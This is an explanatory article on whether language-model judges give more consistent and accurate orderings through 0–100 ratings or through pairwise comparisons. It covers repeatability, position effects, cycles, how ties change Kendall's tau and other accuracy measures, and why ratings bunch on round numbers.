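# Ratings versus pairwise comparisons: which gives a more consistent ordering from a language model

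## Two ways to get a ranking from a language model

A large language model can rank a set of items, such as essays, search results, exam questions or other models' answers, in two ways. It can rate each item alone, say from 0 to 100, and sorting the ratings gives an order. Or it can compare the items two at a time, picking the higher-ranked one each time, and the wins and losses give an order. Researchers also call a rating an absolute, direct or pointwise score, and a comparison a pairwise judgment. The two methods often give different orders even with the same model, and studies disagree about which is steadier and which is more accurate.

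### Four answers, rated and compared

Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" and four short answers:

- W: Freezing pushes the water molecules further apart, so ice is less dense than the liquid.
- X: Ice is less dense than water.
- Y: Ice floats, without any question, because it has air inside it.
- Z: Cold things rise.

Ordering the four answers by quality requires a prompt, the text that a model receives and replies to. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives one for each format. The rating prompt tells the model that it is "an expert AI evaluator" and asks it to rate one response to a user's query from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. It ends with "Provide only a single integer score from 0 to 100, with no explanation." A program sends this prompt four times, once with each answer.

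The comparison prompt contains the question and two answers, Response A and Response B. The model must judge them on "relevance, helpfulness, clarity, and completeness" and answer the question "Which response is better?" It can reply "A", "B" or "TIE", but may choose a tie "only if the responses are truly indistinguishable in quality". It must also give a confidence from 1 to 5. Four answers make six pairs, so the program sends this prompt six times. The replies in the table are made up to show how the results are recorded.

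| Answer | Rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| W | 85 | 3 (over X, Y and Z) |
| X | 85 | 1 (over Z) |
| Y | 60 | 2 (over X and Z) |
| Z | 10 | 0 |

The ratings put W and X level at the top, then Y, then Z. The comparisons give W, Y, X, Z. Each is an implied order, because someone works it out from the model's replies and the model never states it. The two formats give different results on two of the six pairs, and each such pair is called a format disagreement. W and X have the same rating, but W wins their direct comparison. X is rated 25 points above Y but loses to it in direct comparison.

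The format may not account for both, because the prompts also list different criteria. The rating prompt lists accuracy, while the comparison prompt lists relevance instead. Y is confident and wrong, so a prompt that leaves out accuracy might favour it in either format. Isolating the effect of the format requires two prompts that match as closely as possible, though they can't match completely. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the rating prompt is a near-copy of the comparison prompt with two additions. It defines a scale, so that ratings from separate calls mean the same thing, and it steers the model away from the middle of that scale, where ratings would otherwise cluster. Comparison prompts have additions too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on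 the practice, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues include a warning in their comparison prompt not to be swayed by the order or length of the answers or by the assistants' names, which their rating prompt doesn't have.

### What the judge's reply is

A language model in this role is called a judge. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. When asked for a score from 1 to 7, it might assign 0.6 to "6", 0.3 to "5" and 0.1 to "7". When asked to compare two items, it assigns most of the probability to "A", "B" and whatever stands for a tie.

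Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can get a 6 one time and a 5 the next. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities as they are, lower values favour the more likely tokens, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, points out that identical prompts can get different replies even at temperature 0, because the way a provider's computers batch requests and round numbers can change the result.

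An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to sample a reply. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected score, which is the average of the scores from 1 to 7 weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, the expected score is 5.8, while a single reply would most often be 6. For comparisons, they took the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" (a tie), once with each answer in first place, and combined the two sets.

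The verdict probabilities are harder to interpret when the judge writes an explanation first, as the prompts of Zheng and colleagues require, because they then depend on the explanation the model has just sampled. A probability of 0.98 on "A" is also only the chance that the model will write "A" next, not the chance that A is better, and Landesberg found that the two often differ widely.

### Four meanings of "consistent"

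Repeatability is how consistently a model gives the same answer to the same prompt. One can measure it by sending the rating prompt for X fifty times and counting how often 85 comes back, or by sending the comparison of X and Y fifty times and counting how often each wins. Repeatability is the main subject of Yagubyan's study, which tested both methods. Yagubyan also argues that a judge's reliability "is not a single property", and separates this random variation from bias toward the first position, sensitivity to the prompt's wording, and disagreement between different judge models.

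Ratings from a single round always fit one order, because numbers can be sorted, but pairwise comparisons may not. If the judge prefers W to X, X to Y and Y to W, its preferences form a cycle, and no order satisfies all three. The judge may also show a position effect, preferring whichever of W and X comes first. Ratings avoid both problems by construction, so their consistency is little evidence that they are good. A judge that gave every answer 85 would never contradict itself, but its ratings would be useless for ranking.

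Consistency also includes agreement between the two formats. A judge can give the same answers every time within each format and still produce different rankings. For example, it might always rate X at 85 and Y at 60, but always choose Y when comparing the two directly.

Checking whether the order is right requires a reference order from outside the model, such as measured facts or a ranking by human experts. In the ice example, anyone who knows a little physics would put X above Y, so the ratings do better on that pair, but they don't reflect that W explains more than X. (The replies are made up, and other made-up replies would have favoured the comparisons.) Zheng and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that high consistency may not imply high accuracy. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer, in both formats, would give the same answers each time, avoid cycles and show no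 disagreement between formats, but it would be wrong wherever the shorter answer is better.

Conversely, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that a judge may flip its verdict on many pairs of nearly equal items and still recover a good overall order, because the flips tend to average out. They object to choosing judges by their overall inconsistency. So a study that finds ratings more repeatable need not contradict one that finds comparisons closer to human rankings, even if both use the word "consistent".

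### Uses and call counts

Judges of this kind rank chatbots on public leaderboards and choose among several answers a model has written to one question, the use Landesberg studied. They also help select training data. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities, including educational value. They then trained a much smaller model on those comparisons to rate every document in a large collection.

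In search, a language model reorders documents that a faster system has fetched. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (2026) describes an early rating method that asks the model for a "yes" or "no" on each document and sorts the documents by the probability of "yes". The comparison method asks the model which of two documents is more relevant to the query. Other methods put a whole list of documents into one prompt. Outside search, schools and exam boards have essays to grade, and researchers have used both ratings and comparisons to estimate how hard exam questions are.

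Sometimes the intended use determines whether to ask for ratings or comparisons. A pass mark or partial credit requires a score that is meaningful on its own, and knowing that one essay is better than another doesn't tell you whether either is good. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) accordingly associates ratings with grading and with reward models, which score a model's answers during its training, and comparisons with collecting preferences.

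When either format would work, the number of model calls matters. Rating each of n items once takes n calls. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if the model compares each pair in both orders.

| Items | Ratings | All pairs, one position | All pairs, both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 15 | 15 | 105 | 210 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 999,000 |

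In *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design* (2025), the 105 comparisons among 15 items took 42 minutes and cost $0.47. That is cheap, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Each comparison also uses more tokens than a rating because its prompt carries two items. In Landesberg's test with four answers per question, six comparisons used about 2.4 times as many tokens as four ratings with one judge model and about 2.1 times as many with another.

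Pairwise comparison can be done with fewer model calls. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) compares the usual two calls per pair with a single call that presents the items in random order. Position can still affect the result for any one pair, but random ordering stops it from favouring the same items throughout. Another way to save calls is to skip some pairs. *ListK* (2026) describes a database system, LOTUS, that uses model comparisons in quicksort, a standard sorting method that infers the order of many pairs from earlier answers. These inferences are reliable only if the answers fit a single order. In *Action-Aligned Retrieval with Pairwise Multimodal Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Search* (2026), reordering the top ten candidates took about nine comparison calls per search, compared with ten rating calls. For hundreds of exam questions, *LLMs as Judges and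 Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing only a sample of the pairs and estimating a score for each item from the results.

Ratings also lose some of their advantage in number of calls if each one needs repeating to average out the noise. Rating each of four answers five times takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 12.

### Two opposed expectations

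In 1927, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* showed how to use pairwise comparisons to build a scale for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. An observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, so Thurstone used how often one item beats the other to measure the distance between them. Two specimens are far apart on the scale if one wins 99 times in 100, and close together if it wins 55 times in 100.

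Later writers argued that comparing is easier than rating, a claim Thurstone's paper doesn't make. The psychologist Donald Laming held that "All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another", and Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, made the case for grading students' work by comparison. Wettig and colleagues cite Thurstone and Pollitt in support of using comparisons with a language model. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* claims that models, like people, are much better at comparing than at rating. The company runs essay assessments by comparison and offers AI judges, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

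Advocates of this tradition are more confident than the evidence warrants. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, found that advocates rarely cite anything beyond Thurstone and Laming, and rarely mention Laming's other remark, that "these judgments are little better than ordinal". Comparison has produced reliable rankings in schools, but this may be partly because many judges look at each script, whereas ordinary marking gives it one or two readings. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, agree that comparing is the simpler task, but stress that much also depends on the statistical model that turns the judgments into scores.

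Comparisons also remove the effect of some examiners being stricter than others. That problem largely disappears when one model does all the rating, but it returns if someone replaces the judge model. Zheng and colleagues expected a replacement to shift ratings more than it would shift comparisons.

Tripathi and colleagues hold the opposite view, that a judge is harder to distract when it rates items alone. When two equally good answers appear side by side, they may differ only in tone or length, yet the judge is pressed to choose between them. A judge rating a single answer doesn't face that choice. Zheng and colleagues had worried that a judge rating answers singly may miss subtle differences between them. Both groups' views imply that comparison magnifies small differences. The two groups disagree about whether the judge ends up rewarding W's fuller explanation or Y's "without any question".

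## How consistency and accuracy are measured

Nearly every measure of consistency or accuracy works on pairs. A set of n items has N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each format gives one of three results for a pair: the first item ranks higher, the second does, or they tie. A comparison gives that result directly, while with ratings, the item with the higher number ranks higher. Researchers check the results against the judge's other answers, the other format, or a reference order. They treat ties in different ways, and that choice alone can change which format scores better.

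### Repeatability

The simplest measure is the chance that two runs of the same prompt get the same answer. If the judge gives answer v with probability p(v), then

repeatability = Σ p(v)²

where the sum covers all possible answers. A judge that prefers X to Y in 80% of runs gives matching verdicts with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

*Rating Roulette* applies a stricter test and counts how often three runs all match, which the same judge would pass only 52% of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots, *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that even the steadiest model, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment three times in only 61.3% of cases. It also reports Krippendorff's alpha:

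alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because a judge that rates almost everything 4 out of 5 will usually repeat its ratings by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, but Qwen 3 reached 0.563.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Yagubyan measured how often comparison verdicts flipped between runs, and both judges averaged about 14% over 29 tasks. On many tasks the verdict never changed, but each judge had eight tasks where it flipped more than 20% of the time, in some cases nearly half the time.

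These figures can't be compared directly between formats. A 0–100 scale allows 101 answers and a comparison allows two or three, so ratings will change more often, even when the order stays the same. If W scores 85 in one run and 84 in the next, it still ranks above Y at 60. A fair test is to rate all the items twice, compare all the pairs twice, and count the pairs whose result changed in each format.

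A judge can also be highly repeatable and strongly biased. For example, a model that always picks the first answer would have perfect repeatability. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of all the judges, at 0.992, but also one of the largest position effects and the third-lowest agreement with the labels of a benchmark for judges.

### Swapping the positions

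Let y(i, j) be the verdict when item i comes first and item j second: 1 if the judge prefers i, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. If position has no effect, y(j, i) = −y(i, j). The share of pairs that break this rule is

swap failure rate = (number of pairs with y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) / N

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in SAGE, its test suite for judges, and counts a tie in one order and a winner in the other as a failure. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) leaves those cases out of its swap-flip rate, which counts only pairs where the same position wins twice. A judge can therefore lower that rate by saying "tie" more often. The paper's order consistency is the share of pairs with the same winner in both orders or a tie in both, which equals one minus the swap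 failure rate.

Random variation also causes swap failures. A judge with no position effect that picks X in 60% of runs will pick different winners in two calls 48% of the time, whether or not the order is swapped. Separating the two causes takes several runs in each order. If X wins a share p₁ of the runs when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second, the position effect is p₁ − p₂, where random variation cancels out on average.

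Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, do the same with graded verdicts, from +2 (the first item is much better) to −2. Let f be an item's average verdict when it comes first and r the average when it comes second. A real preference changes sign when the item moves and a position effect doesn't, so

position effect = (f + r)/2, preference = (f − r)/2

If f = 1.5 and r = −0.5, the position effect is 0.5 and the preference is 1. Judges also compared an answer with itself, where any verdict other than a tie must come from position.

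### Cycles

Kendall and Smith's measure, from 1940, counts circular triads, which are cycles of three items. It needs a winner for every pair. In any three items that fit an order, exactly one beats both of the others. An item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 such triads, so adding this up over all items gives the number of triads without a cycle. The rest are circular:

t = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

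The largest possible value, t_max, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. The coefficient of consistency, written with the Greek letter zeta, is

ζ = 1 − t/t_max

It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

The coefficient ζ means little for short lists. Suppose a judge compares every pair of five items, and every verdict fits the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beats A. The items have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so the number of circular triads is t = 10 − (3 + 3 + 1) = 3. The maximum is 5, so ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, although only one of the ten verdicts is out of order. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would average 0.5, because each triad has a one in four chance of being circular. With 30 items, the same reversal of top and bottom would give ζ = 0.975, while coin tosses would average 0.09.

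ζ can also miss errors. If A ranks just above B in the true order, and the judge prefers B to A but gets every other pair right, there are no cycles and ζ = 1, even though the judge's order is wrong.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary methods to show that a high ζ doesn't mean the order will be the same next time. One method shuffles the items before each run and answers every comparison to match, so it never produces a cycle and its ζ is high, but its orders are unrelated from run to run. The other gives the same circular answers every time, so its ζ is low but its result is perfectly stable. In the paper's experiments, three small open models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model had the highest ζ on all four datasets, but a Qwen model had the most similar orders between runs on all four, even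 though its ζ was the lowest on three of them.

If the model can declare ties, the definition of non-transitivity has to cover them too. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a violation when X beats Y and Y beats Z but X doesn't beat Z, or when X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X doesn't tie with Z. Its non-transitivity ratio is the share of all groups of k items that contain at least one violation. Larger groups are more likely to contain a violation, so ratios for different k aren't comparable.

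Violations of transitivity that involve ties aren't necessarily mistakes. A person may be unable to tell 20 grams from 21, or 21 from 22, and still notice that 22 is heavier than 20. Brocai and Becker recorded a tie whenever swapping the positions of the two items changed the winner. They found practically no full cycles with any of six judges, but between 3.6% and 29.3% of triads had two ties and one winner.

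### The fewest verdicts to change

Another way to measure contradiction is to ask how many verdicts would have to change before all of them fit one order:

d = the smallest number of pairs, over all possible orders, on which the verdicts differ from the order

In the five-item example, d = 1 because reversing "E beats A" is enough to remove every cycle. This seems a fairer description of the inconsistency than ζ = 0.4. A program can find d for five items by trying all 120 orders, but ten items have about 3.6 million orders, and long lists need a more efficient search or an approximation.

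The true order is one of the orders in that search, so a judge makes at least d errors. It can make many more. For example, a judge that gets every pair backwards has d = 0, because its answers fit the reverse of the true order exactly.

Feng and colleagues allow ties in the order and include both presentations of each pair, so every swap failure requires at least one change. As a result, their measure mostly repeats the swap failure rate, although it is meant to capture contradictions across the whole set of answers. On their easier questions, each with 15 pairs of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a swap failure rate of 0.072, which accounts for at least 1.08 of the 1.09 changes measured per question. On the harder questions, swap failures account for at least 3.75 of 4.08 changes.

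### Why ratings always pass

Any single round of ratings fits an order, even if the numbers come from rolling dice. It contains no cycles, needs no changes to make it consistent, and has no positions to swap. Finding fewer cycles with ratings than with pairwise comparisons is therefore not evidence about the judge.

Like an order based on single ratings, the final order computed from pairwise comparisons has no cycles, because cycles occur only among the separate verdicts. A fair test of the two formats can therefore compare their final orders, either between repeated runs or with a reference order. Another fair test is to have the model rate both items again for every pair. Item X might then get 85 when paired with Y and 78 when paired with Z, so the ratings could form cycles too.

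### Accuracy, and what ties do to it

Comparing an order with a reference order starts with three counts. C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order, and T the number the judge leaves tied. If the reference order has no ties, pair accuracy can mean any of the following:

- strict: C/N
- half credit for ties: (C + T/2)/N
- ties left out: C/(C + D)

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. Its two common versions differ in how they treat ties:

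tau-a = (C − D)/N

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − ties in the reference) × (N − ties from the judge))

Without ties they are equal. Each tie from the judge makes the denominator of tau-b smaller and so raises the score.

Spearman's rho uses the distance d between an item's positions in the two orders:

rho = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

When items tie, each gets the average of the positions they occupy, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of positions. Because rho squares the differences in position, one large misplacement can lower it sharply. If a judge puts the best of five items last and keeps the others in order, rho is 0 and tau is 0.2.

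Whether ratings or pairwise comparisons score as more accurate can depend on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge rates five items, listed from best to worst in their known order, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 5. Two pairs are tied and the other eight are right. Pairwise comparisons of the same items give a complete order with two neighbours swapped, so nine pairs are right and one is wrong. Ratings are then more accurate if ties are excluded, and comparisons are more accurate if ties count as errors.

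| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pair accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Half credit for ties | 90% | 90% |
| Ties left out | 100% | 90% |
| Tau-a | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tau-b | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The comparisons score higher on strict accuracy, the ratings score higher on three measures, and the two methods score equally on two others. Which measure is appropriate depends on what happens to the ties. If a program breaks them at random, it will get one of the two tied pairs right on average, so half credit and tau-a describe the result correctly. If ties are acceptable, as when sorting essays into grades, leaving two similar items tied may be better than putting them in the wrong order.

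Gondara and colleagues show that this matters in practice. They had judges score 15,406 answers in several formats and measured agreement with scores from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. These are the results for one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Comparison of every pair | 0.34 | 0.30 |

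Accepting or rejecting each answer is the best format under tau-b, which adjusts for ties, and the worst under tau-a, which does not. Its tau-b score is far ahead of that for comparisons, but it left the top place tied on 78% of questions, so the program had to choose at random. The 0–100 ratings beat the comparisons on both measures, but the test put comparisons at a disadvantage by showing each pair in only one order.

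Pooling answers to different questions favours ratings by construction, as counting cycles does. Spearman's rho across all the answers was 0.72 for the 0–100 ratings and 0.28 for comparisons. The judge had only compared answers to the same question, so an answer could score well because the others were poor. The gap was smaller within each question. The 0–100 ratings put one of GPT-4's top-scored answers first 61% of the time, compared with 54% for comparisons and 36% for a random choice.

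The reference order may have ties of its own. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied expert scores for machine translations and found that up to 53% of pairs were level, mostly because neither translation had an error. A judge that also gives those pairs a tie is right, and neither version of tau rewards it. In their example, the experts score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong on one pair of 15. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong on six. Tau-b can hardly separate them (0.78 and 0.77), and tau-a favours the worse one (0.47 and 0.60). They recommend an accuracy that includes shared ties:

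accuracy = (C + pairs tied in both) / N

This gives 93% and 60%. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026), which describes a contest for automatic judges, uses the same rule. The rule penalises a scorer that uses long decimals, because such a scorer almost never produces a tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied when they differ by less than some threshold, and choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

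A judge's average tau-b can also rise without its ordering getting any better. If a judge gives every item in a group the same rating, tau-b is zero divided by zero, and in practice researchers drop the group from the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding one scorer's numbers into a few wide bands. Its average tau-b rose by a large margin because the hardest groups became all ties and dropped out. A coarse rating scale can have the same effect by accident.

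### Agreement between ratings and comparisons

Wang and colleagues measure format disagreement with the conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = (pairs where the ratings and the comparison give different results) / N

A pair counts as a conflict if the two formats favour different items, or if one gives a tie and the other a winner. The ice example from earlier has two conflicts in six pairs, or 33%. Leaving out W and X, which have equal ratings, would give one in five, or 20%. (The similar name "conflict rate" in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) refers to disagreement after a position swap.)

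Two fairly accurate formats can still conflict often. Suppose each gets every pair right with probability 0.8, with no ties, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Ratings and pairwise comparisons disagree on 32% of pairs, although they are equally accurate. At the same accuracy, their disagreement would range from 0% if they made their errors on the same pairs to 40% if they never erred on the same pair. This conflict ratio alone can't show which format is wrong.

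Ties put a ceiling on agreement. Suppose the ratings tie on 60% of pairs and the comparisons on 5%, and in both formats the remaining pairs split evenly between the two directions. For each possible result, the formats can agree no more often than the one that gives it less often:

| Result | Ratings | Comparisons | Most they can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| First item higher | 20% | 47.5% | 20% |
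| Second item higher | 20% | 47.5% | 20% |

Agreement can't exceed 45%, even if the judge never reverses its ranking of a pair between formats. If the results in the two formats were unrelated, agreement would be 22%. A conflict ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the tie rates of both formats.

### Separating noise from systematic disagreement

If both formats vary from run to run, some of their conflicts will be chance. Estimating how many requires repeated calls for each pair. Let p be the share of comparison calls that choose X over Y, and q the share of rating runs that put X higher, with ties split evenly. The probability that a random comparison disagrees with a random rating run is

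disagreement = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term covers runs where the comparison favours X and the ratings favour Y, and the second covers the reverse.

Suppose a model chooses a safe bet over a risky one in 8 of 10 calls, so p = 0.8. When it prices each bet alone, the safe one gets the higher price 30% of the time, the risky one does 60% of the time, and the prices tie 10% of the time. Counting each tie as half, q = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The disagreement between the choices and the prices is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

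Part of this has to be there however the calls are matched up. In 100 comparisons and 100 pricing runs, 80 comparisons favour the safe bet but only 35 pricing runs do. At least 45 of the comparisons that favour it must then meet a pricing run that doesn't. In general,

disagreement ≥ |p − q|

which is 0.45 here. The other 0.14 could be chance. If p and q were both 0.5, disagreement would also be 0.5, but the lower bound would be 0 and chance could explain all of it.

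The lower bound can be well above zero even when both formats usually favour X. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.7 it is 0.25, because the comparisons favour X more often than the ratings do. A true reversal requires p and q to be on opposite sides of 0.5, as with the two bets. Small samples also inflate the bound. If the true values of p and q are both 0.5, ten comparisons and ten rating runs will still give an average gap of about 0.18. The gap has to be calculated for each pair before averaging, because reversals in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out.

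### Close pairs and the final order

All the pair measures so far give every pair the same weight. Brocai and Becker's objection to this, mentioned earlier, rests on the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each item a hidden strength θ, and

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

With a strength gap of 0.1, the stronger item wins 52.5% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is almost as likely and is little evidence of an error. The stronger item wins 95% of the time when the gap is 3, which makes a verdict for the weaker one strong evidence of an error. Flipping a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by the size of the gap. Flips between close items have little effect on the final order, but they make up most of the inconsistency that the usual measures record.

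In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that all matched a human's choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The final order worsened steeply as more of the disagreements fell on widely separated pairs. The effect was smaller when the judges agreed with the human more often, and also when they guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing.

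They then tested six small models as judges on two sets of texts that people had already assessed: 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays, graded from 1 to 6. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders, and they used a Bradley-Terry model to turn its verdicts into a ranking. The results for the reading passages show how often each judge chose the same text when the order was swapped, and how well its ranking matched the teachers'.

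| Judge | Same choice, all pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma-3-4B kept its choice on only 22% of pairs, a very poor score on the usual measure, but its ranking was nearly as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Gemma-3-12B produced the best ranking, although it was less consistent overall than four of the other five models.

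Across the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the pairs furthest apart had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.56 for consistency on all pairs and 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs, and neither was statistically significant. As Brocai and Becker acknowledge, a real but moderate relationship could easily miss significance with only 12 points, so consistency on all pairs may still be somewhat useful. Consistency on the furthest pairs predicts accuracy much better, but calculating it requires a reference order, which could be used to measure accuracy directly.

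Feng and colleagues viewed consistency measures more favourably. Across 13 models, the swap failure rate correlated at 0.80 with errors on one benchmark for judges and at 0.89 with errors on another. But those benchmarks score separate choices between answers rather than full rankings. The first also uses pairs that differ greatly in quality, where Brocai and Becker would expect consistency to be informative.

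Brocai and Becker tested only comparisons, on educational texts, but the conflict ratio has the same weakness, because a disagreement over two nearly equal essays counts as much as one over the best and the worst. This matters more when ranking 200 essays from weak to strong, where errors on close pairs do little harm, than when choosing the best of four similar answers, where nearly all the pairs are close.

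## From ratings to an order: coarse scales, ties and sampling noise

The judge reads one item at a time and assigns a probability to every rating on the scale. The program records one rating per item, either the most likely one or a random draw, and then sorts the items by those ratings. Recording a single rating discards how widely the probability was spread and whether the rest of it lay mostly above or below that rating. Sorting discards the size of the gaps, so 85 against 84 counts the same as 85 against 10.

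Suppose a judge rates two answers, G and H, from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0% | 70% | 30% | 4 | 4.3 |
| H | 30% | 70% | 0% | 4 | 3.7 |

G's expected score is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. A program that takes the most likely rating records a 4 for both answers, so it has to leave them tied or pick one at random, even though the judge's probabilities clearly favour G.

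If two answers are both rated 4, no formula applied to those ratings can separate them. Landesberg rescaled five judges' ratings to fit the reference scores better. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but the judges got no better at choosing the best answer to a question, because answers with equal ratings still had equal ratings after rescaling.

If the program draws each rating at random instead, G ranks higher when it gets a 5, or when it gets a 4 and H gets a 3, which happens 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the time. The other 49% of the time, both get a 4 and tie. H never ranks higher, but only because 4 is the only rating both answers can get. With more overlap, random draws would also reverse some pairs.

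### Why ratings bunch

A scale with many values doesn't help if the judge uses few of them. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 of the 101 values, so rounding its ratings to 20 levels barely changed the number of ties.

Ties occur partly because ratings cluster on round numbers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, examined the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to ratings from 1 to 99. Multiples of 5 had an average probability of 0.036 each, compared with 0.002 for each adjacent number. The 19 multiples of 5 therefore held about two-thirds of the probability.

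Models tend to give familiar numbers even when the scale makes them awkward. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 scales in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave answers the maximum rating in 78.9% of cases, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5%. The researchers don't claim to know why, but part of the reason may be that models learn from text in which people also prefer round numbers.

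Another cause is that some judges rate even the worse answers highly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate pairs of answers on a scale from 1 to 10, where GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. The preferred answers nearly always got high ratings, often above 8, but some judges also gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. They suggest that most answers look good when the judge has nothing to compare them with.

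Judges sometimes bunch their scores in the middle or at the bottom of the scale instead of the top. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines clinical scoring, where models cluster in the middle and avoid both ends. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that when rating summaries on a scale from 2 to 6, small Llama models mostly gave a 4 and small Qwen models mostly gave a 2.

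### From bunching to ties

If a share s(k) of the items gets rating k, two items picked at random tie with probability

tie rate = Σ s(k)²

If a model used twenty values equally often, its tie rate would be 5%. GPT-5-mini gave the maximum rating 78.9% of the time, so its tie rate is at least 0.789² = 62%. Many of the answers were solutions to maths and science problems and may have deserved full marks, but ratings that tie most answers for first place provide little ordering.

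Ties are even more common among answers to the same question. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's ratings tied on 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. By the formula above, that is about the tie rate expected with fewer than two equally common ratings. GPT-5 used 20 different values, but 74% of the variation in its ratings was between questions and only 26% was between answers to the same question. In a sample of 500 questions, 99% had at least two answers that shared the top rating.

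The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but 0.27 within questions, which matters when the aim is to pick the best answer. Choosing the top-rated answer, with ties broken at random, gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

### Noise in repeated ratings

The rating can also change from one run to the next. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings of each answer at temperature 0.7 and counted how often a rating matched the most common of the ten. The share that matched was 70–80% for the steadiest judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, but only 40–50% for the least steady, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

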